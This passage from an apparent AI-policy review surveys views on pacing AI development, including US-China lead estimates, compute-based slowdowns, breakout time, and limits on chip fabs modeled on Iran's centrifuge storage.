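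There is less agreement on whether to pace AI development at all. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks stopping AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing more promising but says nobody has settled what it means. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would prepare for it by developing verification technology and extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

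ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs an agreement before it slows its own AI development. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. A slower American industry would give Chinese companies less to learn from, so the United States could keep much of its lead. This supports slowing down at home, but a domestic slowdown would place no obligation on Chinese fabs.

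Pacing through computing power also provides almost no breakout time by itself, because the companies keep their accelerators and could return them to capability research within days, long before any fab made new ones. But it could provide time to negotiate and carry out limits on fabs. Iran moved its surplus centrifuges into storage within six months, so a year might be enough to seal some chipmaking tools if governments agreed early. Converting a fab to mature chips takes a year or two and would probably still be under way when the delay ended.
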